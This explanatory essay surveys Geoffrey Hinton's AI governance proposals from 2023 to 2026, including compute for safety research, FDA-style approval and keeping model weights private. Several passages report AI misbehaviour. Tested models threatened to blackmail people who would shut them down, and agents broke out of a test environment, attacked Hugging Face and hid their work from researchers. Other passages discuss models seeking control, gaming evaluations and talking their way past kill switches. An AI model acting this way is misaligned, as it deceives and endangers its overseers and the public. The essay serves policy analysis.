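# Geoffrey Hinton's policy proposals for governing advanced AI

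## What Hinton has proposed since 2023, and why

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. He did much of the early work on artificial neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for that work. Today's chatbots run on neural networks. In May 2023, aged 75, he left Google, where he was a vice president and engineering fellow. According to Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he left partly because of his age, but also because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence and wanted to speak freely about the risks.

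Since 2023, Hinton has made four main proposals. He wants AI companies to give about a third of their computing power to safety research and to keep the weights of their large models private. He also wants countries to ban military robots and governments to pay a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. In 2026 he also pressed for a rule that developers prove a model safe before they release it, as drug companies must with new medicines.

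Compute is the computing power used to train, run and study AI models. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. One way to alter it is fine-tuning, a further round of training that changes what the model does at a small fraction of the original training cost.

### Three harms

Hinton sorts the dangers of AI into three kinds in the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026). People can misuse AI for cybercrime, for corrupting elections or for autonomous weapons. Companies can replace most of their workers with it. And AI itself may take over "because it's a better form of intelligence".

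The proposals match these harms fairly well. Keeping weights private would deny criminals and terrorists a powerful model to fine-tune for their own ends. The ban on military robots also addresses misuse, although the likely misusers are armies. Basic income is for people who lose their jobs. Devoting a third of compute to safety research addresses the danger of AI taking control. Requiring proof of safety before release could address misuse, loss of control or both, depending on what the tests look for.

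Hinton ranks the problems a little differently from what his proposals suggest. He told a Canadian Senate committee on 26 February 2026 that the corruption of elections was among the most urgent problems, with unemployment next, and described loss of control as a longer-term threat (Senate of Canada, *Evidence*, 2026). None of his main proposals deals directly with elections.

### Why he expects to lose control of AI

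Hinton's reasoning starts with copying. A person's knowledge sits in the connections of one brain, which nobody can copy into another, so people have to pass on what they know in words. A digital model's weights are numbers, so a company can run thousands of identical copies, let each one learn from different data, and then merge the changes so that every copy has what all of them learned. Hinton said in the University of Toronto announcement that future systems will be "billions of times better at sharing information than we are". Even if he is right about the speed of sharing, such a system could still reason badly.

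His second reason in 2023 was that AI might have a better learning algorithm than the brain. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and he put the technology behind ChatGPT at between 500 billion and a trillion. Yet he told the interviewer in Fortune (2023) that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person. This is suggestive at most, because GPT-4 was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and that alone could explain the difference.

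Hinton also expects AI to surpass people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reported his explanation from a conference in New York. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, began by imitating expert moves and became far stronger once it learned from games it generated itself. Hinton thinks language models can do something similar by reasoning from some of their beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another. Because the contradiction reveals an error, the model can then correct itself without new outside data. He told the senators that most experts expected AI to become more intelligent than people within 20 years. By September he was saying within a decade, according to Wood (2026), in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*.

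The last step in the argument is that nobody knows how to control something more intelligent than its makers. The difficulty comes from subgoals, the intermediate aims a system works out for itself while pursuing the goal it was given. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports an example from Hinton's interview with the *Atlantic*, in which an AI is told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would see that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live better, and would leave them alone. But Hinton thinks intelligence helps only if the system's main concern is human well-being, and at present its main concern is whatever goal it has. Staying switched on and having control also make almost any goal easier to reach, so a capable system has a reason to seek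 both.

He points to two pieces of evidence. In safety tests, models have threatened to blackmail people who were going to turn them off. And in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had been told to work out how to exploit a software flaw. They found out how to collaborate and hid what they were doing from the researchers. Both cases show systems deceiving or threatening people in pursuit of an assigned goal. Neither was an attempt to take over the world, but Hinton predicts that far more capable systems would make one.

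Hinton favours building something like maternal instincts into AI, so that it cares about people even when it could push them aside. He told the senators that nobody knows whether this is possible. He said he thinks "we're toast" if nobody finds an answer before AI becomes more intelligent than people.

### His estimates of the risk

Hinton has given several estimates of the risk from AI. Fox 32 Chicago's *'Godfather of AI' issues 'dire' warning about future of humanity* (2025) reports that he told CBS in spring 2025 that there was a 10–20% risk of AI taking control from humans. At an event covered in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he put the chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20%, and added that "these numbers are all just gut feelings". Lichtenberg's June 2026 article gives his estimate of the risk of human extinction within 30 years as 10–20%. Semafor's *Top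 AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him telling the BBC in September that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate".

Days later he told ABC Radio in Australia that nobody knows what figure to give. By Wood's account, the honest range was well above 1% and well below 99%. On 21 October, the headline of *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026) quoted him as seeing "a 1% chance it will destroy us". A month later, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) quoted him as again seeing "a significant chance" of extermination.

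Some of this spread arises because the estimates cover different outcomes (losing control, catastrophe and extinction) and different time spans. But the 10% from September and the 1% from October both concern the end of humanity, and 1% is outside the range he had given ABC Radio. These figures are hard to treat as measurements, and Hinton doesn't ask anyone to treat them that way.

In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said the 10–20% figure was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Huang is right that the figure isn't based on data, but Hinton's comparison is still a fair answer, since a risk can be worth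 acting on before anyone can measure it. The comparison does leave out what people would lose by forgoing AI, which Hinton himself expects to be hugely valuable in health care and education.

Hinton conceded to the senators that he was wrong to predict in 2016 that AI would displace radiologists. Radiologists now work with AI and read more images. Booth (2026) reported on 3 November, in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, that Hinton has since warned AI might cause a major incident by the end of 2027, for example by temporarily knocking out the power supply or financial networks.

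### Why he looks to governments

Hinton thinks competition prevents companies from dealing with the risk themselves, even though they don't want to lose control of their own products. In New York, he said that someone with stock options who wants to build a trillion-dollar company quickly will "just build a huge computer and get on with it", while someone who cared about the future of humanity would try many different approaches in the hope of developing better beings. At the Senate hearing, a senator read out his remark to the BBC that "the invisible hand is not going to keep us safe" and that only government regulation can force big companies to do more safety research.

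Hinton told the committee that regulation should let companies make a lot of money, but only by doing things that are good for people. At a 2026 conference in Geneva, he mocked the industry's picture of regulation as a brake, saying that opponents of regulation "want a very fast car with no steering wheel", according to Digital Journal's *Unregulated AI like speeding with no steering wheel* (2026).

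Hinton thinks governments will act only if voters push them. He draws on the example of climate change, where energy companies got what they wanted from politicians until the public understood that burning carbon was warming the planet, and then politicians felt pressure from the other side. He sees his job as helping the public reach a similar understanding of AI. He also argues that if Europe, Canada and South Korea together insist on tests, American companies may accept them everywhere, because they want to sell the same chatbot in every market. This is his answer to the worry that a country with strict rules will lose out to a country with none. He expects even rivals such as the United States and China to cooperate on preventing an AI takeover, since no government wants one.

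This is a theory about politics, and Hinton told the senators that he was "a complete amateur at policy" and was not testifying as an expert. He knows as much as anyone about how neural networks learn, but his proposals on taxation, arms control and the design of a regulator need support from people who study those subjects.

### Should AI slow down?

Hinton has changed his proposals more than once. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. Hinton thought profit had won out over safety even though OpenAI was set up to favour safety. In IT World Canada's *The world according to Hinton*, he said the priority was to work out how to make AI benevolent, and that slowing down was "not feasible" and "not the main point".

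In October 2025 Hinton nevertheless signed the Statement on Superintelligence, a public call to prohibit developing superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported it. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) includes a report on the statement among its links to Hinton's earlier open letters.

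Four months later he told the Canadian senators, "I don't believe in slowing it down." He thought a slowdown would be impossible because AI has so many good uses, unlike the hydrogen bomb, which he said is only good for blowing things up.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures can catch up (ABC News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety*, 2026). He proposed first bringing outside evaluators into Anthropic. Leading companies in democracies would then agree limits on how fast capabilities advance, and coordination with authoritarian governments would follow. Hinton told ABC Radio that the warning was sensible, and that it would be foolish to build systems smarter than humans before knowing how to control them. Later that month he told the *Atlantic* that a slowdown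 by the companies was better than nothing but not good enough, and that governments needed independent evaluators to test models.

In October he said in a podcast that AI would not stop and should not, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. He wanted AI to be approved before release, and thought that perhaps only a year or two remained to prepare. On 13 October he joined more than 400 scientists in an open letter asking for an international body to set standards for containment, which means keeping AI models inside the environments where developers test them. Developers would report to it every security incident involving a containment failure, and the reports would eventually become public.

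The February and September statements conflict, since Hinton went from not believing in a slowdown to endorsing one. The 2025 statement is also hard to reconcile with his February testimony. A ban on superintelligence would in principle leave medical and educational AI alone, but the companies pursuing superintelligence are building on the same general-purpose models that doctors and teachers use, so an effective ban would slow those too. The October positions are compatible with either view, since a regulator can require tests and incident reports without limiting the pace of development, and slowing development does not mean stopping it.

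Hinton's position probably changed between February and September partly because of the Hugging Face attack and partly because the companies' own position had changed. He had objected that competition made restraint hopeless, but by September OpenAI and SpaceX had backed Anthropic's call. In November Kennedy placed him firmly in what she called the "slow it down, fast" camp. She quotes him asking whether one should join a safety-minded company and hope it gets there first, or try to slow everything down.

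### Objections to the diagnosis

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thinks the danger is greatly overstated. He believes the wish to dominate comes from humanity's evolution as a social species and that intelligence alone does not produce it. He expects engineers to choose the objectives of AI systems and improve the safeguards step by step, as they did with aircraft. LeCun has also argued that language models plan poorly and lack a grasp of the physical world, so superintelligence is not close. The coordinated attack on Hugging Face is evidence against at least his claim about planning.

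His point about domination is better, but it doesn't answer Hinton's argument, which doesn't depend on AI wanting to dominate. A system could take control because control is useful for its task. The two agree that people could, in principle, give AI safe objectives, but they disagree about whether ordinary engineering will achieve this in time. Aircraft engineers learned from crashes, but with AI, "if it takes over, you don't get a second chance", Hinton said in his October interview with the *Guardian*.

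Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, rejects Hinton's description of language models as new "beings". In June 2026 he wrote that they are "interactive fiction" trained to predict the words of actual beings. Hinton believes the models really understand. He says a model turns each word into thousands of features and adjusts them until the words of a sentence fit together, and he thinks the brain does much the same. The dispute matters less to policy than either man suggests, because an agent that breaks into a company's computers does the same damage whether or not it understands anything.

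Other critics say present harms should come first. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* argued that fear of extinction was distracting from the risks AI already posed. Hinton answered, in the University of Toronto's *Risks of artificial intelligence must be considered as the technology evolves*, that the existential risk was real and that people needed to work out in advance how to deal with it. He has always included present harms among the dangers he lists.

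Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued for attention to present harms at the same Senate hearing. She said AI systems had already produced wrong translations in immigration and health care settings and had wrongly denied people housing and health benefits. The victims were disproportionately poor or disabled. "There is nothing hypothetical to consider here," she told the senators. Hinton worries about systems that are too capable, but most of Raji's research is about systems that companies and agencies deploy before they work properly.

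Yet Raji also asked for a law requiring developers to evaluate their systems before deployment, with access for independent auditors, which is close to what Hinton wants. Their remaining disagreement is about what the tests should look for first. Raji would start with the failures people are reporting now, and she wants monitoring to continue after release because many of those failures appear only when a hospital or a benefits office starts using the system.

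## A third of computing power for safety research, and proof of safety before release

Hinton has changed his demand for safety research several times, both in the share he wants companies to commit and in the resource they would take it from. Hemmadi (2023) reports in *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety* that he and Yoshua Bengio at first argued for a ratio of safety spending to other AI spending as high as one to one. In October 2023, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) asked for less in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, calling on big technology companies and public funders to give at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. *Science* published the paper the following May.

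In June 2024, Hinton wanted companies to use 20–30% of their computing resources to study how AI might escape human control (BNN Bloomberg, *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says*). By April 2025, his figure was "like a third" of their computing power (CBS News, *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*).

A third of a budget differs from a third of computing power because budgets also pay for salaries. The budget share proposed in the 2023 paper also covers more topics than Hinton's proposal, including bias and the values of the many populations AI will affect. Hinton doesn't say whether his third includes the computing power used to serve customers.

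None of these sources derives the one-third figure. The paper says only that a third would be "comparable to" what companies spend on capabilities, which is a loose comparison because it would leave twice as much for everything else. Bengio and colleagues also cite an estimate that 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. That is good evidence that safety research is neglected, but it doesn't establish whether the right share is 10% or 50%.

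### Why he wants to bind every company

Hinton told the Canadian senators that perhaps 1% of AI researchers, or fewer, work on how people could live with something more intelligent than themselves. He wants experiments on this done while AI is still slightly less intelligent than people, so that people have a chance of staying in control.

Hinton doesn't expect any company to do this alone. He cites Google, which he says was very responsible while it had a big lead. It kept its chatbots in-house to avoid embarrassment, then joined the race after OpenAI built on its research and released a product. He told BNN Bloomberg that if one company pulled out now, the others would keep going. But he thought companies might accept a duty that bound them all, because it would be "equally difficult for all of them".

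A common rule wouldn't affect all companies quite equally. A company short of computing power would have to turn away customers or delay its next model, while one with spare capacity would lose little. Still, the rule would remove the disadvantage of being the only company to spend more on safety.

OpenAI's experience supports Hinton. In July 2023 the company pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured so far to controlling superintelligence, over four years. The pledge didn't cover compute acquired later, so if a lab's compute doubled every year, a fifth of its 2023 stock would be just over 1% of its stock in 2027. OpenAI disbanded the team doing this work in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and Fortune reported that month that it had never received anything close to 20%.

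### What the research is supposed to find

Hinton's idea of giving AI maternal instincts dates from at least August 2025. People would be in the position of a baby whose mother wants to protect it, rather than trying to dominate a more intelligent system (Fortune, 2025). The broader aim is AI that is good in itself, not just because somebody is watching. He told the senators that Bengio had a quite different idea and that many different research efforts were needed.

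Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected that this was the wrong way to frame the problem, and that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. She has a point, because mothers often overrule their babies, and adults may not want to be looked after in that way. Hinton would answer that people won't be able to stay in control, so a system that cares about them is the best they can get. LeCun saw Hinton's proposal as a simplified version of his own plan to build systems that can only pursue the objectives people give them, within fixed guardrails.

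Checking whether the research has worked is the harder problem. Bengio and colleagues warn that advanced systems may behave differently during evaluations. It would therefore be hard to tell a model that cared from one that had learned to act caring in tests.

### How much labs spend now

CBS News asked the AI labs it had mentioned how much of their compute went to safety research, and none gave a number. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work had used about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of 13–20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research and development done by AI used about 12%.

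The 6% figure is shaky. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) points out that it covers one week and relies on best-effort labels. The figure also leaves out compute used to serve customers. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing implies that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. If all the rest had gone to research, safety's share of the total would have been about 4%.

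The definition of safety matters even more. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 45 to serve customers and 55 for research and development. Of those 55, the lab uses 5 to study how to control models and to test them for dangerous abilities. Another 15 go to a late stage of training that teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The other 35 go to making models more capable.

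| What counts as safety | Units | Share of all compute | Share of research and development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control research and testing | 5 | 5% | 9% |
| The same, plus training that includes refusals | 20 | 20% | 36% |

The same lab could miss Hinton's target badly or already meet it, depending on whether late-stage training counts as safety work. Both ways of counting are defensible. Refusal training, which is part of that stage, prevents harm, but the lab would do most late-stage training anyway because nobody would pay for a chatbot that ignored instructions. If a law required a third of computing power for safety without defining safety, companies could comply by relabelling existing work.

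Measuring results instead of inputs has a similar problem. Ren and colleagues found in *Safetywashing* (2024) that scores on many safety benchmarks closely track a model's general capability, so a company can appear to make progress on safety just by building a bigger model. Scores on some other benchmarks don't, which suggests that people can measure safety separately from capability in some areas but not yet in all of them.

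Gan, an economist, has estimated how much this confusion would increase the risk of catastrophe. In his model, a regulator must set a lab's compute shares before knowing how safety research works. In one version, the wrong choice raises the probability of catastrophe by as much as 5.9 percentage points. Finding out whether safety work also advances capability would eliminate this added risk, while finding out whether safety research is unproductive wouldn't reduce it.

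An auditor would also need better records than labs keep. Anthropic runs its compute as one pool and assesses it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the outside evaluators Amodei wants to bring in would monitor how the company allocates compute, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. If that works, a required share of compute for safety research would be much easier to enforce.

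### Is a third the right amount?

Economists can justify spending very large sums on reducing AI risk. Charles Jones, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), starts from the value American regulators place on a life, roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than annual US output per head. But this justifies only spending that reduces the risk, and it doesn't establish how a lab should divide its computing power.

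Gan does look at that division. His imaginary lab starts with 5% of its compute in safety research, and he assumes that half of what it learns about safety needs no dedicated compute at all. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, *s*. Relative to the starting point, the speed of learning is therefore

½ + ½ × √(*s* / 5%).

Doubling the share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth, and raising it to a third speeds it up by about 80%. In his main scenario, the lab can devote nearly 15% of its compute to safety, which cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%, or to 51% if it does more of the safety work early. Those probabilities depend on another group's scenario and on assumed returns, so they don't establish that 15% is a better share than a third, but they do show why the last units of compute may contribute much less than the first.

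One objection is that safety research lacks ideas and people more than computing power. The 2023 paper partly concedes this, saying that bigger models alone won't solve the open problems and that some may require breakthroughs. Hinton's 1% figure also refers to researchers, not computing power. A lab that moved a third of its computing power to safety tomorrow might not have enough good experiments to run.

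But Leike's team did run short of computing power. Hinton also told the senators about a student who left a Toronto institute, where he could have 100 dedicated chips, for one of Elon Musk's companies, where he could have 100,000. AI agents now do some of the research themselves, so computing power can partly replace scarce researchers, which was hardly possible when Hinton first asked for a third. The case for his proposal is stronger in 2026 than in 2023, though raising the share over a few years would be more sensible than jumping to a third immediately.

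### Testing and reporting

Hinton has put more weight on testing in 2026. He told the senators that companies should have to disclose the tests they ran before releasing a chatbot and the results. Tests should cover "everything we know that might go wrong", and Canada should apply the rule to any chatbot used there. He said that releasing one without very extensive testing for whether it might encourage suicide "ought to be a crime". Testers should also check how easily people can trick a model into explaining how to make a bomb. The safeguard against this is even easier to remove once a company has released the model's weights.

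Hinton thinks AI is easier to test for bias than people are, because testers can freeze a model's weights and measure it. People change their behaviour as soon as they know someone is testing them. He called this the "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker whose diesel engines cheated on emissions tests. But freezing the weights doesn't stop a model from recognising a test, so this advantage probably won't carry over to tests for deception.

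Hinton had earlier backed a California bill, SB 1047. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans, hire auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Hinton described it to the senators as "rather mild" and said the reasons for the veto "aren't quite clear". Newsom's stated reason was that the bill singled out the most expensive models even though smaller ones can also be dangerous. Smaller models can be misused, but the systems Hinton expects to take control would be among the most expensive.

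Hinton doubts that a kill switch would stop a superintelligence, because the AI could persuade whoever controls the switch not to use it. A shutdown requirement would still be useful for today's agents, which are less persuasive.

### Approval on the model of new medicines

On 6 October 2026 Hinton went further, saying in a podcast interview that AI should face at least as demanding a process as new drugs do. A company can't simply invent a drug and sell it, he said. It has to convince the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which takes a great deal of work and about a billion dollars. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the interview in *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). The idea had come up at a closed briefing for US senators, according to 虎嗅网. Hinton left the briefing slightly more optimistic, though he noted that the senators who attended were the ones already worried about AI.

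A reporting rule lets a company release a model with poor results as long as it discloses them, while an approval rule requires the company to satisfy a regulator before release.

Much of Hinton's idea was already in the 2023 paper, though Shibu (2026) called the idea new in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. Bengio and colleagues wanted developers to make a "safety case", a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system's risks stay within acceptable limits. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already do this. Governments would set the limits, hire experts to check the argument and hold developers liable if it later proved false. *Affirmative safety* (2024) develops a similar approach for high-risk AI.

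Critics of approval worry that patients and scientists would wait longer for useful systems, since drug trials often take years and AI companies replace their models within months. But companies already delay some releases. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after tests raised doubts about whether it would stay within its permissions, and Anthropic says it has held back releases so that safety measures could keep up. The more serious timing problem is that few countries could build a competent AI regulator in the year or two that Hinton thinks may remain.

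Requiring approval could also entrench the biggest companies. A billion dollars is less than a fifth of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, but it would bankrupt most start-ups. The 2023 paper proposes exempting small, predictable models and low-risk academic research. That would protect most of the field, but not a new company trying to catch up with the leaders.

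A stronger objection is that tests can't prove safety. Hinton's own paper with Bengio and colleagues says that evaluations can sometimes reveal dangerous capabilities but "cannot reliably rule them out". A drug trial tests one substance against one illness, whereas a general-purpose model has millions of uses, and users keep finding new ones. Unlike a drug, a model might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

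Approval at release would also come too late for some dangers. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test environment. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed an internal model that the company has no plans to release. A rule about releases would not apply to that model unless those plans changed. Hinton's comparison with medicines is easier to explain, but the 2023 paper's proposal is better on this point because it gives outside auditors access from the start of development.

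### What the law requires now

In November 2026, Hinton was still calling for independent evaluation before release, according to Libnanews' *IA : Hinton réclame des contrôles avant diffusion* (2026). American states have moved towards requiring developers to report on safety, but not to get approval before release. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. Developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). This is close to what Hinton asked of Canada, except that the companies choose the tests.

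New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to produce frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes further with a law that will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any state according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

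At the federal level, a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, yet that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. In October, *Lawfare* called the result a "de facto" licensing system. Under this system, officials can block a model, as Hinton wants, but AI companies have no published standard of proof to plan around, as drug companies do.

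In September, six AI and chip companies agreed with the White House to let independent auditors assess their controls, though Gan notes that the accord sets no compute aside for safety research. Anthropic drafted a federal bill, leaked in October, that would override much state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the bill was not clearly better than passing no bill.

### What outside assessors can establish

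The best evidence on how approval might work comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend, from very low to low. In a review of that part of the report, published on 20 October, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards or training.

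METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence.

So outside assessors can correct what a company says about itself, at least when they have access to information the public doesn't. They couldn't prove the models safe, and the main reason for thinking the risk is low will weaken as models improve. On this evidence, a regulator could have approved Anthropic's models if the standard was that catastrophe be unlikely, but not if Anthropic had to rule out misalignment. Hinton's comparison with the FDA doesn't settle which standard to use, and the 2023 paper leaves that choice to governments.

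## Keeping the weights of large models private

Hinton has argued since 2023 that companies shouldn't publish the weights of large models. If a regulator approves a closed model and later discovers a danger, it can order the developer to withdraw it, but nobody can withdraw a model whose weights have been published, because copies are already on other people's computers.

### Why Hinton opposes publishing weights

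Hinton sees the cost of training, which can exceed $100 million for a large language model, as the main barrier between criminals and a powerful model of their own. Publishing the weights removes that barrier, because criminals can take the finished model and pay only for fine-tuning. *The Godfather of AI weighs in on engineering controls for superintelligent AI* (Buntz, 2024) reports that Hinton called open-sourcing large models "crazy", since "cyber criminals grab those weights and fine-tune it".

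Fine-tuning can also undo a model's refusal training, as Hinton warned the Senate of Canada committee. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) agree in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that this is often easy. A company that keeps its weights private has other defences, such as monitoring requests and banning users, but no company can impose these on a downloaded copy.

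Hinton often calls publishing weights "open-sourcing", though it differs from publishing software code. Programmers can read source code, so an outsider can spot a bug and send in a correction. Weights are billions or trillions of numbers, and nobody can read them to find the ones that make a model help with a cyberattack. Publishing them also gives away the product of an expensive training run without revealing how the developer made it. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

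As early as May 2023, Hinton said after a lecture in Cambridge that open source "enables more crazies to do crazy things", according to Tech Monitor. In October 2024 he said that a rule against releasing the weights of big models would be the most important regulation of all. He later said it was already too late for such a rule. When he raised the subject with Canadian senators in February 2026, he asked for research on making safeguards harder to overcome rather than a ban on releasing weights.

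### Are weights like nuclear weapons?

*AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says* (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, 2024) reports that Hinton urged regulators to concentrate on keeping large language models closed. On 9 February 2024, he told a Toronto conference that open-sourcing big models was like being able to buy "nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an electronics chain. He had made a similar comparison in November 2023, after Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, asked on X whether open source could have stopped Skynet, the AI that takes over in the *Terminator* films. Hinton replied, "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer." LeCun answered that AI is meant to make people smarter and that he couldn't see the relevance of a weapon meant to destroy cities (Benzinga's *Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too*).

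The comparison with nuclear bombs is good in one respect. The hardest part of making a bomb is getting the enriched uranium or plutonium, and governments limit the spread of bombs largely by controlling those materials. Training is a similar obstacle for AI, and released weights are even harder to control because they are so easy to copy.

But an open-weight model has everyday uses in places like hospitals and schools, while a bomb has very few uses, a difference Hinton himself stressed to the senators. Defenders can also use open-weight models against attacks by other models. *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to contain the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that Hugging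 Face turned to GLM-5.2 after guardrails stopped leading American models from helping.

The comparison is more convincing for biology. In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, Dario Amodei argued that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years. Vaccinating a population takes longer than fixing a software flaw, which a company can often do in days.

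### The case for publishing weights

LeCun has long argued that letting a few companies control the AI systems everyone depends on would be more dangerous than releasing the weights. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute also considers preventing a concentration of power the clearest argument for open models.

In July 2026, more than 200 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, signed an open letter called *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and that competition lowers prices. On safety, they say closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, whereas many independent researchers can test open ones. They concede that developers lose control of weights after publishing them.

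The argument about outside scrutiny is partly right. Nobody can check weights the way programmers check code, but researchers can experiment on them directly, and AISI says some of its safety research requires access to them.

Many of the signatories also stand to gain. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and companies that build products on other firms' models want cheaper ones, as Forlini (2026) points out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. Anthropic, the most prominent company not to sign, sells access to closed models, so its doubts also fit its business interests. Amodei agreed with the signatories about access and competition, but he thought it at least as likely that wide access would help attackers more than defenders.

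Hinton's alternative in 2023 was for "a few big companies – preferably in several different countries" to develop the technology and work out how to control it. This is hard to square with his view that those companies put profit before safety. His proposal makes sense only if governments regulate the companies strictly, as he wants, but a government could also misuse a handful of powerful models.

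### What do open weights add to the risk?

Defenders of openness often say critics should look at marginal risk, the harm people could do with a newly released model that they couldn't already do with closed models, older open models or the internet. If a criminal can find the same instructions with a search engine, a model that repeats them adds little risk.

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, applied a test of this kind to its Inkling models and described it in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). The company tested the models itself, had four outside organisations test them, and fine-tuned them to see how dangerous they could become. It concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that from existing open-weight models.

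This is a sensible way to judge one release, but it can go wrong over many. If each company publishes a model only slightly more dangerous than the best one already available, every release passes the test, yet after ten releases the total increase could be large. Thinking Machines partly recognises this problem. It says that staying behind the most dangerous models is not sufficient, and it also considers whether a model makes harmful abilities easier to use.

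The comparison with closed models also leaves out the secrecy that open models give attackers. A hacker who uses a closed model risks revealing methods and targets to the company running it. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that this risk had discouraged attackers from using AI agents, and that GLM-5.2 removed it. Closed models can still be misused. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 targets. But Anthropic detected the campaign and banned the accounts, which it couldn't have done if the hackers had run a model on their own machines.

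### Does withholding weights still work?

The dispute is now about whether keeping weights private still constrains anyone when rivals publish theirs. Withholding weights at least delays misuse if the best closed models are well ahead of the open ones, but it doesn't limit what criminals can do if they can download an equally capable model for free.

Several groups have measured the gap between open and closed models. AISI compares the two on hacking tasks. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a general index (*Open-weight models*), and Barry uses a similar index for hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, assessed GLM-5.2. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days an open model takes to match a closed model's earlier score.

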